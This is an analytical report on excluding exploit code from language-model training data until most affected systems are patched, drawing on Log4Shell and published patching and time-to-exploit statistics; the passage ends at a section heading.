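# Excluding exploit code from AI training data while its targets remain unpatched

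## What would be excluded, and for how long?

Some of the text on the public internet is code for breaking into computers. Developers of large language models could permanently exclude all of this code from their training data, or exclude none of it. They could also wait until most computers with a particular flaw have been fixed before including the code that attacks it.

### Terms from security

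A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should forbid, such as reading another user's files or running commands on someone else's server. A publicly known vulnerability normally has a *CVE record* (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public entry that gives it a standard identifier. *PoCEvolve* (2026) counted 359,627 such records on 22 June 2026. The record for CVE-2021-44228, MITRE's *Apache Log4j2 JNDI features do not protect against attacker controlled LDAP* (2021), consists of a short description, the affected versions and dozens of links. The record contains no attack code, but some of the links lead to such code.

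A *patch* is a change to software that removes a vulnerability. It protects a system only once the system's owner installs it, and the *patch gap* is the time between the patch's publication and its installation on a given system. The *open share*, S(t), is the fraction of affected systems still unpatched t days after a stated starting date. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability with no public fix. An *N-day* is a vulnerability that is publicly known but not yet fixed on every system.

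*Exploit code* is a program that uses a vulnerability. It ranges from a reliable attack tool to a *proof of concept*, which shows that someone can trigger the flaw but may not give them control of the system. Published exploit code is not evidence of an attack. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026), a study of vulnerability timelines, at first counted 2,225 entries from a public archive of exploit code as sightings of attacks. After those entries were relabelled, the number of vulnerabilities apparently exploited before disclosure fell from 458 to 86.

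### Terms from model training

*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of building a language model. The model learns to predict text across an enormous collection of documents, from which it gets most of its factual knowledge. The *data freeze* is the date after which no new documents enter the collection, and the "knowledge cutoff" that developers publish approximates it. The *release lag*, L, is the time between the data freeze and the model's release to users, and the *service life* is how long the model then stays in use.

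*Filtering* means removing documents from the collection before training starts. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), for example, used it to remove knowledge about biological threats, not exploit code. Its pipeline flags any document with two or more terms from a blocklist and sends the flagged documents to a classifier.

### One vulnerability from report to the present

CVE-2021-44228, better known as Log4Shell, is a flaw in Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to record their activity. Thousands of software packages include Log4j, often without their users' knowledge. The early dates below come mostly from the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), a US government inquiry. Two more dates come from the CVE record, and the date of the public proof of concept comes from Tenable's *CVE-2021-44228*.

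| Date (2021) | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November | An engineer at Alibaba Cloud privately reports the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, which looks after Log4j, and encloses a proof of concept |
| 26 November | Apache reserves the CVE identifier |
| 1 December | A technology company sees the earliest known use of the flaw, which looks like someone testing the engineer's proof of concept |
| 5 December | Apache commits a fix to its public code repository, without an advisory |
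| 9 December | A Chinese security company posts a redacted screenshot of an exploit on WeChat, and attempts to use the flaw follow at once |
| 10 December | Apache releases a fixed version and publishes the CVE record; a proof of concept is public; the US agency CISA adds the flaw to its KEV catalogue, a list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited |
| 14 to 28 December | Apache releases three further versions, for related flaws that researchers found in the meantime |

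CISA's deadline for fixing Log4j was 24 December 2021, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2026), but the work is still unfinished five years later. When the vulnerability was disclosed, more than 99% of downloads of Log4j's core component were vulnerable versions, according to Woollacott's *One-in-ten log4j-core downloads are still vulnerable* (2026). Sonatype, which tracks these downloads, put the share at 40% in 2022, as SC Media reported in *Vulnerable instances of Log4j still being used nearly 3 years later*, and at roughly 13% in 2025, in its own *Exploring Unnecessary Risk*. The most recent count that Woollacott gives is 10.3%.

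Download counts give only a rough estimate of the share of systems still unpatched, because one download can be installed on thousands of servers and a forgotten old server downloads nothing. Still, a measurement of running software gave a similar figure. According to data from the firm Contrast Security, cited in IT Pro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?*, 12% of Java applications used vulnerable versions of Log4j in late 2024.

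Attackers still exploit Log4Shell on unpatched systems. The Hacker News' *BO Team Exploits Log4Shell in VMware vCenter, Compromises Russian Firm's Code-Signing Server* (2026) describes an intrusion at a software developer that called in the security company Kaspersky in June 2025, three and a half years after the patch. In 2022, the Cyber Safety Review Board called Log4j an "endemic vulnerability" and predicted that it would stay in systems for perhaps a decade or longer.

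### The rule

The time-limited rule appears to have no published specification. The version here is a reconstruction from the general idea, with no author to credit.

Choose an *exclusion threshold* θ, a fraction between 0 and 1. Let the decision date be the day on which the developer settles what goes into the training data, in practice at or shortly before the data freeze. For each vulnerability v, let t be the number of days from v's starting date to the decision date, and S_v(t) the open share of v on that day. Then:

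> Exclude a document if it contains exploit code for some vulnerability v with S_v(t) > θ. Otherwise admit it.

A zero-day has an open share of 1 because no patch exists, so any threshold below 1 excludes its exploit code. CVE records, advisories and patches stay in the training data because they are not exploit code. Exploit code for old flaws that most owners have fixed also stays in.

The *exclusion window*, W, is the number of days for which the open share stays above θ. If owners patched at a steady proportional rate, so that the open share halved every h days (the *half-life*), the window would be

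W = h × log₂(1/θ).

If the share of targets still unpatched halved every 60 days (an invented figure), exploit code would be excluded for 60 days with a threshold of 50% unpatched, about 199 days with 10%, and about 399 days with 1%. Each halving of the threshold adds 60 days.

Real curves may not fall so steadily. If Log4Shell's download share is treated as the open share, a 50% threshold would have admitted the exploit code by the time of the 2022 measurement, and a 20% threshold by 2025 at the latest. With a 10% threshold, the code would still be excluded today, because the share is 0.3 percentage points too high. If a curve levels off above the threshold, an exclusion described as temporary never ends.

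Fresh vulnerabilities are much easier to classify. Java4Shell, a flaw in the Java runtime, was patched on 17 November 2026. *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that attackers were already trying to exploit it two days later, while several vendors were still working on fixes. CrowdSec had seen no mass exploitation by 30 November (*Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938)*, 2026). Almost any sensible threshold would exclude Java4Shell exploit code from the training data of a model with a data freeze in early December 2026.

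If the exclusion period starts when a vulnerability's CVE record appears, it will usually start late, because the fix is already public and an attacker who reads the patch has a head start. Log4Shell's fix was in a public repository five days before its CVE record appeared. In the 26,803 cases that *PoCEvolve* examined, the fix came before the record 97.1% of the time, by a median of 18 days and a mean of 147.

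What the rule excludes also depends on when exploit code appears. In the data behind *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* the first recorded proof of concept came a median of 610 days after disclosure, although the data would not include earlier code published in places the researchers did not track. By then many of the flaws may have been patched, leaving the rule nothing to exclude. But *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) found a median of 12 days among serious vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue with public code, so the rule would mainly affect code for flaws that attackers actually use.

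### Excluding everything, or nothing

Advocates of permanent exclusion have proposed leaving out far more than exploit code. One proposal, posted online for discussion, would exclude every CVE, along with material on general classes of vulnerability, exploitation techniques, the built-in defences of operating systems and common security tools. The proposer argues that this knowledge is narrow and self-contained, so a model trained without it would lose little else. Legitimate specialists could train their own narrow models. Criminals would have to do the same, or obtain a model's parameters and train it further, and both take money and skill. The filter would not need to catch everything, because models need many examples to learn something well.

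A commenter objected that such a model would write insecure code, that programmers would put it on the internet without careful review, and that attackers would take over the machines running it. The commenter did not expect the model to warn users about gaps in its knowledge, or users to listen if it did.

The proposer answered that writing safe code and attacking code require different knowledge. Programmers need to know the common kinds of mistake and how to avoid them, and the proposer agreed that this material should probably stay in the training data, at least for models that write code. They do not need to know the particular vulnerabilities of the past few years, which mostly help people attack unpatched systems. The proposer conceded that a model might need specific cases to learn the general lesson, but expected the effect of excluding them to be insignificant.

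That answer gives up much of the original proposal. Its firmest support is for excluding recent, specific vulnerabilities, which is close to what the time-limited rule covers. If the commenter is right that models learn safe habits from real cases, the time-limited rule still leaves many old cases for them to learn from.

At the other end, a developer may exclude nothing, and some deliberately add security material. *MiST* (2026) describes extra cybersecurity training on about 1.5 million texts, drawn partly from records that pair vulnerable code with its fix. There is also a political case against filtering. *Position* (2026), a critique of alignment methods as possible tools of censorship, warns that simple filters remove specific facts of any kind quite easily, and that a change to public data can spread to other developers' models without their knowledge.

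The threshold θ determines where the rule falls between these positions. At θ = 1, the rule admits everything. As θ approaches 0, it excludes exploit code until the last system is patched, which may never happen for something like Log4j. Even then, the rule would be narrower than the proposal for permanent exclusion because it would not exclude textbooks.

### The case for a time limit

The argument for a time limit is that exploit code becomes less dangerous as fewer systems remain vulnerable, but stays useful. Suppose that including a piece of exploit code in the training data does harm c × S(t), where S(t) is the share of systems still vulnerable at time t, and has a constant value b for teaching and defence. Exclusion is then worthwhile as long as c × S(t) > b, or S(t) > b/c. The threshold b/c is the ratio of the code's lasting value to the harm it would do if every system were vulnerable.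 Someone who thinks the value is negligible will want a threshold near zero, while someone who thinks it exceeds that harm will want no exclusion.

This model is crude because harm depends on the number of open systems as well as the share. In Log4j's case, the Cyber Safety Review Board wrote of hundreds of millions of potentially affected devices, and a tenth of that is still tens of millions. Exploit code is also useful to defenders before the window closes. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* turns public proofs of concept into rules that detect attacks in a system's logs. For 33 of the vulnerabilities it examined, exploit code was public a median of 22 days before the first published detection rule. An AI model trained on the code could help defenders during those days, which fall inside the window.

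Security people already accept time limits on *embargoes*, in which those who know of a vulnerability keep its details private until a fix is ready. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Dahlman, 2026) gives 14 days as the longest acceptable embargo for issues reported to one group of open-source security mailing lists. Unlike an embargo, which keeps the details from everyone else, an exclusion withholds code from one model's training but leaves it on the public internet.

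Ending an exclusion need not mean building a new model from scratch. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that a developer could train filtered dual-use content (material with both harmful and legitimate uses) back into a model reasonably efficiently, while doing so would remain quite expensive for an adversary. This helps only developers who keep control of the model. The developer of an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download, cannot recall or update every copy.

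For the time limit to do its job, four things have to be true:

1. Exposure falls predictably. A developer has to be able to expect that the open share will drop below the threshold, and roughly when. Log4Shell's long tail is a reason for doubt.
2. Someone can measure it. The rule calls for an open share for each vulnerability on the decision date, and even for Log4j, one of the most closely watched flaws ever, the public figures are mostly download counts.
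3. The model is in use during the window. If the release lag is longer than W, most owners have patched before the first user arrives, and the exclusion protects very little.
4. The model needs the code. *Position* holds that a model cannot produce information absent from pretraining unless later training or the material in front of it supplies the gap. A model that can search the web may simply find the exploit there, and a sufficiently capable one may work it out from the patch.

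## How long do vulnerabilities stay unpatched?

A time-limited exclusion works only if the share of vulnerabilities still unpatched falls at a predictable rate. Several security companies measure how fast their customers patch, and their published figures range from 9 days to more than five months. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the companies count different things and measure from different starting dates.

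### Counting the flaws that nobody has fixed

The most common statistic is the mean time to remediate, the average number of days from finding a vulnerability to fixing it. Companies usually calculate it from closed cases alone. As Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life* points out, a security team can then improve its average by fixing the easy cases and leaving the hard ones open.

The research firm Cyentia Institute gives an example of 1,000 cases, each of them one vulnerability on one machine. When data collection stopped, owners had closed 750 cases and 250 were still open. The closed cases took a mean of 70 days to close, with a median of 20. Counting each open case as fixed on the day a scanner last saw it raises the mean to 108 days and the median to 24, even though none of those 250 cases had been fixed.

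Survival analysis, which takes its name from studies of how long patients live, uses the open cases without guessing when they will end. For each day, the analyst takes the cases that are open and still under observation, and finds the fraction that owners fixed that day. One minus that fraction, multiplied by the previous day's result, is the open share. Cyentia's example begins like this:

| Day | Open and under observation | Fixed that day | Open share afterwards |
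|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.990 |
| 1 | 990 | 27 | 0.963 |
| 2 | 940 | 23 | 0.939 |

Day 2 starts with 940 cases instead of 963 because no scanner rechecked 23 cases that were open on day 1. Those cases count until their last scan and then drop out. This method, the Kaplan-Meier curve, assumes that owners patch the cases that drop out at the same pace as the rest.

In the example, about 36% of cases are still open after three months, although the median is only 20 days. The half-life is the point at which the curve crosses 50%, so a curve that stays above 50% has no half-life. The true mean can't be calculated either if the longest-running case is still open, as it is here.

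### Flaws in CISA's catalogue

Qualys, which sells vulnerability scanning, analysed 1.01 billion records from its customers in *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026). Each record follows one vulnerability on one machine. The records cover only flaws in CISA's KEV catalogue and span four years, each running from November to October. The table gives the share still open at various times after CISA listed the flaw.

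| Days since KEV listing | Year to Oct 2022 | Year to Oct 2023 | Year to Oct 2024 | Year to Oct 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 32.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 25.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 280 | 19.8% | 8.7% | 6.4% | 9.7% |
| 364 | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |

CISA launched the catalogue in November 2021, so the earliest column covers organisations that were still getting used to it. After that, patching improved for two years and then got worse.

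Qualys also reports that the median time from detection to closure was 9 days in both of the last two years. This is compatible with 35% of cases being open at day 28, because the median covers only cases that owners eventually closed and is counted from when a scanner first finds the flaw on the machine. Counted from the KEV listing, the median for closed cases in the latest year was 13 days. Owners closed 91.1% of all cases, and half of that is about 46%, so roughly 54% should have been open on day 13, which is between the 68.1% and 35.0% in the table.

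The figures in Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report, for which Qualys supplied data, are much worse. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* (2026), more than 13,000 organisations fully remediated only 26% of their KEV vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time from detection to a full patch rose from 32 days to 43. "Fully" presumably means that an organisation has patched every affected machine. If a company has 14 such machines, and each independently has a 91% chance of being patched within the year, the company patches all 14 only 27% of the time. Real failures cluster, since an organisation that neglects one server tends to neglect others near it, but a single unpatched machine still prevents full remediation. The exclusion rule uses the share of systems, so the Qualys figures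 are a closer match.

In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026), who runs threat research at Qualys, argues that the curve got worse in 2025 because customers patched as fast as before but could not keep up with the load. The number of cases grew by 78% in a year, from 295.8 million to 527.3 million. If Abbasi is right, the 2026 curve could be worse again, because Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) find in *SoK*, a review of AI in vulnerability research, that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled this year. The Qualys records end in October 2025, and Verizon acknowledges in *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) that its data predate the latest frontier models.

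Volume may not be the whole explanation. In the year to October 2024, 80.4% of cases were still open at the end of the day on which CISA listed the flaw. A year later the figure was 85.8%. That rise accounts for 5.4 of the 8.1 percentage points by which the share open at day 7 increased, and almost all of it arose before the listing. When the week is counted from detection instead, the share still open at its end rose only from 58.3% to 60.2%. Perhaps fewer owners patched ahead of the listing because they were busy. But the share open after listing would also have risen if CISA had listed flaws sooner after their patches came out, even if nobody patched more slowly.

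The main difficulty with using KEV figures for an exclusion that starts when the patch comes out is that they count from the listing, and the patch is often older. Some owners have already installed it by then, in 12.1% of cases in the latest year and 16.6% the year before. A window based on these figures therefore has to be lengthened by the time between the patch and CISA's listing. KEV flaws are also unusual. In February 2026 the catalogue held 1,517 of the 315,354 CVEs published to date, and a listing is a public demand to patch quickly.

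The 9% tail is probably too high, because Qualys divides by all 527.3 million cases at every milestone, although it cannot yet have watched flaws listed late in the period for a full year. It counts 47.3 million cases as open at day 364, barely more than the 47.1 million that were open when observation ended. A case that had been open for only a few months when observation ended therefore seems to count towards the one-year tail, whereas a Kaplan-Meier calculation would have dropped it. Qualys warns of the opposite effect, that short observation can make the tail look slightly better than it is. Among cases from the year to October 2024, which Qualys followed for longer, 5.1% were still open at day 364 and 3.6% at the end of observation.

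### Half-lives from one month to five

Most of the commonly cited vulnerability half-lives come from one source, a series of reports called *Prioritization to Prediction*. For these reports, Cyentia analysed data from Kenna Security (now part of Cisco), which ran a platform that companies used to track their vulnerabilities.

Empirical Security reports a vulnerability half-life of 159 days, based on more than 3 billion findings at over 500 firms. Its post offers advice for 2026 but credits the data to volume 2 of *Prioritization to Prediction*, which dates from 2019. Cyentia Institute's summary of that volume, *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 2*, instead gives a median of 90 days among 12 example firms, with 18% of vulnerabilities open after a year. Volume 3, which Kenna Security (2019) announced that March, covered nearly 300 organisations. Its median was 100 days, and 25% of vulnerabilities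 stayed open for more than a year (Cyentia Institute, *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 3*).

Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021) draws on nearly 500 organisations and on CVEs published from 2017 to 2020. Counting from the CVE's publication, it gives a half-life of 97 days where the patch came before any exploit code and 112 days where the exploit code came first. Cyentia's *Patching, Fast and Slow* puts the half-life at about one month, with 16% of vulnerabilities still open after a year. All its charts also come from the older volumes, and the curve covers only "active assets".

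| Source | Whose vulnerabilities | Half closed after | Open after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical Security, data from 2019 | Over 500 firms | 159 days | Not given |
| Cyentia Institute, volume 2, 2019 | 12 example firms | 90 days | 18% |
| Cyentia Institute, volume 3, 2019 | Nearly 300 organisations | 100 days | 25% |
| Cyentia Institute, volume 7, 2021 | Nearly 500 organisations, CVEs from 2017 to 2020 | 97 or 112 days | Not given |
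| Cyentia Institute, charts from older volumes | Active machines only | About 1 month | 16% |
| Qualys, year to October 2025 | KEV flaws only, counted from the listing | About 17 days (interpolated) | 9% |

The half-lives in the table, which range from five months down to two and a half weeks, cover different sets of machines and vulnerabilities, so they don't show that patching sped up. Within the Kenna data, the choice of machines probably explains much of the range. A computer that someone switched off years ago but never removed from the inventory keeps its vulnerabilities open forever, so leaving out such machines shortens the half-life without anyone installing a patch. An exclusion rule should be based on active machines, because nobody can attack a computer that is switched off. The half-life in the Qualys data is even shorter, but it covers only flaws that CISA has told everyone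 to fix, and some owners had a head start on fixing them.

All of these companies also measure their own customers. An organisation that pays for vulnerability management probably patches faster than a dental practice with one old server, and home routers do not appear in this kind of data. The unpatched share across the whole internet is likely higher than any figure in the table.

### Fast products and slow ones

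Patching times differ more between products than between datasets. Volume 7 of the Kenna series compares how long organisations took to close half of the vulnerabilities in each vendor's software. Its chart shows 15 days for Google, 28 for Microsoft, about 130 for Apache (which maintains Log4j), 355 for Cisco, 820 for Linux and 991 for SAP.

Even among vendors whose vulnerabilities are usually patched quickly, some vulnerabilities stay open much longer. Organisations closed half of their Microsoft vulnerabilities in 28 days but took 180 days to close three quarters, compared with the 56 days it would have taken at a constant half-life.

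Cyentia credits automatic updates for how quickly Google and Microsoft products are patched. Patching other machines requires testing, a maintenance window and permission to restart them. In *Patching, Fast and Slow*, owners took 36 days to fix half the vulnerabilities on Microsoft systems and 369 days to fix half of those on network appliances. Severity is a poor guide to patching speed. Owners fixed the vulnerabilities with the lowest severity scores fastest, and those with the maximum score of 10 were among the slowest to be fixed.

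Qualys found the same divide among 52 prominent KEV vulnerabilities. The median time to close was consistently under 14 days for desktop and laptop software, but often months for servers and network equipment. It was 125 days for a flaw in Oracle's WebLogic server and 232 days for one in Cisco's IOS XE, the operating system of many routers and switches.

The overall Qualys curve counts every machine equally. One flaw in Windows can produce millions of cases, so widely used, quickly patched software dominates the total. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) compares average rates across product categories, also for KEV flaws. In nearly every category, more than half of the affected machines were unpatched, and development tools did worst. The exclusion rule applies to each vulnerability separately, however few machines it affects. For a flaw picked at random from the catalogue,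 the share of machines still unpatched may therefore be closer to Tenable's figures than to the 9% or 35% from Qualys.

Automatic updates have delays too. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, examined 18 security fixes for Firefox, a browser that updates itself. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so anyone can read a fix as soon as it enters the source code. The median wait from then until users could install a release with the fix was 19 days. During that wait, close to 100% of installations remain unpatched, however diligent users are. Mozilla has since moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule.

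For Windows, Xiao and colleagues use the timings of Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organisations. Autopatch typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a fleet's enrolled devices, and forces a restart on day 11. Microsoft's earlier target was to have 95% of eligible devices up to date 21 days after a release, according to Redmondmag's *Windows Autopatch Perks* (2024). These schedules are for well-managed fleets, so they are roughly a best case. Lbath and colleagues cite research in which a patch for ordinary desktop software could take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines.

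### Devices that will never get a patch

Manufacturers eventually stop supporting their products. In *Patching, Fast and Slow*, unsupported versions of Windows were patched most slowly. The problem is worse for *edge devices*, such as firewalls, routers and VPN gateways, which sit between an organisation's network and the internet, where any attacker can reach them.

In February 2026 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-02 on edge devices that manufacturers no longer support. *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet CISA published with the FBI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, defines an unsupported device as one whose manufacturer no longer monitors it for defects or issues patches. The directive binds only US federal civilian agencies, but the fact sheet urges everyone else to follow it. CISA's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala,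 said that unsupported devices "should never remain on enterprise networks", according to CyberScoop.

US federal agencies had three months to list their unsupported edge devices, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*. They have one year, until February 2027, to remove those that were already past their support dates, and 18 months to deal with the others they identified. These agencies run a small and closely supervised part of the world's networks, and even under a direct order they get a year to remove equipment that nobody can patch.

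If someone finds a new flaw in an unsupported router, the open share starts at 100% and patching cannot lower it. It can fall only as owners throw the routers away, and only if it is measured against the number in use on the starting date. Suppose that 10,000 were in use on that date and 100 are left. The open share is 1% of the original 10,000, but measured against the routers still in use it is 100% and would stay there until the last one was gone. A workable rule would have to fix the denominator on the starting date. It would also have to specify whether a flaw patched only for current models counts as one vulnerability or two.

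### From a patching curve to an exclusion window

The formula for the exclusion window W in the previous section assumed that the open share keeps halving at a steady rate. The measured curves level off instead. A simple way to allow for that is to split the affected systems into two groups. Owners never patch a fraction p of the systems, and patch the rest with a half-life of h days:

> S(t) = p + (1 − p) × 2^(−t/h)

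For an exclusion threshold θ above p, the window is then

> W = h × log₂((1 − p)/(θ − p)).

If θ is at or below p, the exclusion never ends.

Both numbers come from the Qualys data for the year to October 2025. The tail gives p = 0.09, and the open share of 0.35 at day 28 gives h = 28/log₂(0.91/0.26), or about 15.5 days. With these values, a 20% threshold gives a window of about 47 days, and a 10% threshold gives about 101 days. The curve never reaches 5% because it levels off at 9%.

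Two numbers cannot be expected to reproduce half a billion cases exactly, but the misfit is large where it matters:

| Days since KEV listing | Two-part curve | Measured by Qualys |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 85.8% |
| 7 | 75.5% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 10.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 9.0% | 13.4% |
| 280 | 9.0% | 9.7% |
| 364 | 9.0% | 9.0% |

The curve matches the measured values at day 28 and day 364 because its parameters were set from those two points. In between, it falls much too fast, and at day 91 it is at half the measured value. The formula accounts for machines that get the patch within weeks and machines that never get it, but not for the servers and network equipment whose owners take three to nine months to patch.

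With thresholds of 20% and 10%, the windows measured in the same year are therefore two to three times as long as those from the two-part curve. The next table interpolates between the published points for the last two years.

| Exclusion threshold | Two-part curve | Measured, year to Oct 2025 | Measured, year to Oct 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 47 days | About 97 days | About 59 days |
| 10% | 101 days | About 270 days | About 166 days |
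| 5% | Never | More than a year | Slightly over a year |

A developer who set the window from one year's data would have been wrong by more than a month the next year with a 20% threshold, and by more than three months with a 10% threshold. The "never" in the bottom row is also doubtful, because it assumes the open share never falls below 9%, and in the year to October 2024 it eventually fell below 5%.

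Qualys also publishes a curve for critical KEV flaws in the calendar year 2025, which falls to 11.9% after 90 days, compared with 20.6% after 91 days in the table above. With that curve, the window for a 20% threshold would be about 55 days instead of 97. The gap between the curves is larger than the slight differences Qualys expects from the two-month shift in the reporting year between its two analyses.

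Individual vulnerabilities vary far more. Follina, a flaw in a Windows support tool that became public in 2022, affected about 400 machines at the average organisation in the Qualys data. About 90 were still unpatched 55 days after disclosure, 65 after 91 days and 15 after a year. A 20% threshold would have admitted its exploit code to training data within three months, and a 5% threshold within a year. For the Cisco IOS XE flaw, at least half of the cases were still open after 232 days, so even a 50% threshold would have excluded the code for more than seven months.

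## When do attacks begin, and does published exploit code speed them up?

Owners of vulnerable systems take weeks or months to patch them. Keeping exploit code out of a model during that time helps only if attackers are still active then and would use the code. Some widely quoted figures suggest that attacks now begin before a patch exists. If so, a temporary exclusion might seem to come too late.

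### Four intervals with one name

Security companies use "time to exploit" for at least four different intervals. For Log4Shell they come out like this:

| Interval | Log4Shell |
|---|---|
| Patch to first attack | −9 days |
| CVE record to first attack | −9 days |
| CVE record to KEV listing | 0 days |
| CVE record to first public exploit code | 0 days |

Both negative numbers depend on the sighting of 1 December 2021, which was probably only a test. If that sighting is excluded, the first attacks came on 9 December and both numbers become −1. The patch date is also debatable. If the patch is dated to the day the fix entered Apache's public code repository, the attacks of 9 December came four days after it.

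A KEV listing normally comes after the first attack, because someone has to notice the attack and CISA has to accept the evidence. Public exploit code can appear before or after the first attack.

### The case for a collapse

The best-known series on the time from patch to first attack comes from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The mean was 63 days for 2018 and 2019 and 44 days for 2020 to early 2021, according to SoS-VO's *Time-To-Exploit*. It fell to 32 days for 2021 and 2022 and to 5 days for 2023, according to SC Media's *Zero days account for most exploited bugs last year*. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives −1 day for 2024. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) estimates −7 days for 2025 and concludes that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch comes out.

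Rapid7, another security company, measures the time from CVE record to KEV listing for flaws of high or critical severity. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5.0. The mean fell from 61.0 days to 28.5 (xm4ch1ne, 2026, *The find-fix asymmetry*).

The most dramatic numbers come from the Zero Day Clock, a website that Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig created. It groups exploited flaws by the year in their CVE identifier. These are some of the figures in Zero Day Clock's *Methodology*, from an audit in May 2026:

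| CVE year | Exploited flaws | Median days to exploitation | Exploited by the day of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 771 | 19% |
| 2020 | 359 | 231 | 23% |
| 2022 | 450 | 68 | 34% |
| 2023 | 505 | 5.3 | 42% |
| 2024 | 620 | 0.5 | 48% |
| 2025 | 483 | 0 | 54% |
| 2026 | 44 | 0 | 68% |

Resilient Cyber's *The Zero Day Clock Is Ticking* uses an earlier version of these numbers to argue that organisations once had more than two years to patch and now often have no time. The Clock's site extrapolates the trend to an interval of one hour in 2027 and eventually one minute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Zero Day Clock visualizes and quantifies the effects of AI*. Most of the catalogue dates behind the Clock have no time of day, so they could not confirm a one-minute interval.

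### What Mandiant's mean hides

The mean can be −7 days even when attackers exploit most flaws after the patch. If attackers exploited nine flaws 10 days after their patches and a tenth 160 days before its patch, the mean would be −7 days, although owners had 10 days to patch nine of the ten flaws.

Means are just as sensitive to late attacks. Mandiant's mean of 5 days for 2023 excludes 15 late cases, and including them raises it to 47 days, according to prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks*. That is longer than the 32 days for 2021 and 2022, but the comparison is fair only if the earlier mean included its late cases. The dates are also rough because companies often give only the month or quarter of the first attack, or do not disclose when it happened, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*.

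Of the 138 flaws in the 2023 data, attackers exploited 97 as zero-days and the other 41 only after a patch was out, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. They exploited 12% of the 41 within a day of the patch, 29% within a week, 56% within a month, and nearly all within six months.

These 41 flaws matter more for an exclusion rule than the 97 zero-days that pull the mean down. An attacker who exploits a flaw nobody else knows about already has working code, and that code is normally not on the public internet for a model to learn from. Excluding public code from training could not have prevented those attacks, and can only affect attackers who come later.

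### Slow attacks that nobody has seen yet

In *Zero Day Clock*, jericho likes the idea of the Zero Day Clock project but thinks its chart shows "more of a data skew than anything else", while conceding that this is nearly impossible to prove without the raw data. The critic works on VulnDB, a commercial vulnerability database that competes with the Clock's sources.

One complaint is about how the interval is defined. On the site's front page, it ran from the CVE's disclosure to confirmed exploitation, but on another page it ended when a confirmed exploit became available. According to an older description on Zero Day Clock, the method used the earliest date from any of its exploit sources, including the date a GitHub repository with a proof of concept was created. The current method includes only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

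Another complaint is that a CVE record can appear long after a flaw becomes public. Suppose researchers disclose a flaw on day 0, attackers first exploit it on day 20 and the CVE record appears on day 30. The Clock would record −10 days and count the flaw as a zero-day, although it had been public for 20 days when attackers first used it. For 2024, jericho counts 89 zero-days in VulnDB, compared with 320 on the Clock.

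The catalogues also started late. A flaw published at the end of 2018 was already more than 1,000 days old when CISA's catalogue opened in November 2021, so its interval from publication to listing had to be long, however quickly attackers used it. For flaws published before 2022, the Clock therefore fills gaps with dates from an exploit database kept by the security company VulnCheck. As a result, its figures for the early years partly reflect when code appeared or when a catalogue opened, while those for later years mostly reflect when a catalogue recorded an attack.

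Recent years have the opposite problem, because slow attacks on recent flaws have not happened yet. Imagine that attackers never change their pace. Each year researchers publish 100 flaws that attackers will eventually exploit, all on 1 January to keep the example simple. Attackers exploit 30 on the same day, 15 after 10 days, 15 after 100 days, 20 after 400 days and 20 after 1,000 days. An analyst who counts on 1 April 2026 would find this:

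| Year of publication | Exploited so far | Median | Mean | Exploited on day 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 100 days | 297 days | 30% |
| 2024 or 2025 | 80 | 10 days | 121 days | 38% |
| 2026 | 45 | 0 days | 3 days | 67% |

The median appears to fall from 100 days to zero in three years, even though attackers' behavior has not changed. The Clock's data contain the same effect, because when the audit took place in May 2026, no flaw published that year could have had a recorded interval longer than about 130 days.

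Converting the Clock's percentages back into counts also shows the effect. Attackers exploited about 298 flaws with 2024 identifiers by the day of publication, and about 261 with 2025 identifiers. The percentage still rose from 48% to 54%, because the number exploited later fell more, from about 322 to 222. The 2025 flaws had a year less in which later exploitation could occur.

Missing slow cases cannot explain the whole trend, however, because the number of flaws exploited by the day of publication also rose, from about 52 with 2018 identifiers to about 298 with 2024 identifiers. Some of this rise may be a real increase in early attacks, and some must come from better records. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) links the growth in exploited CVEs since 2024 to companies that began assigning large numbers of CVE records to flaws in WordPress plugins.

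### Little change since 2022

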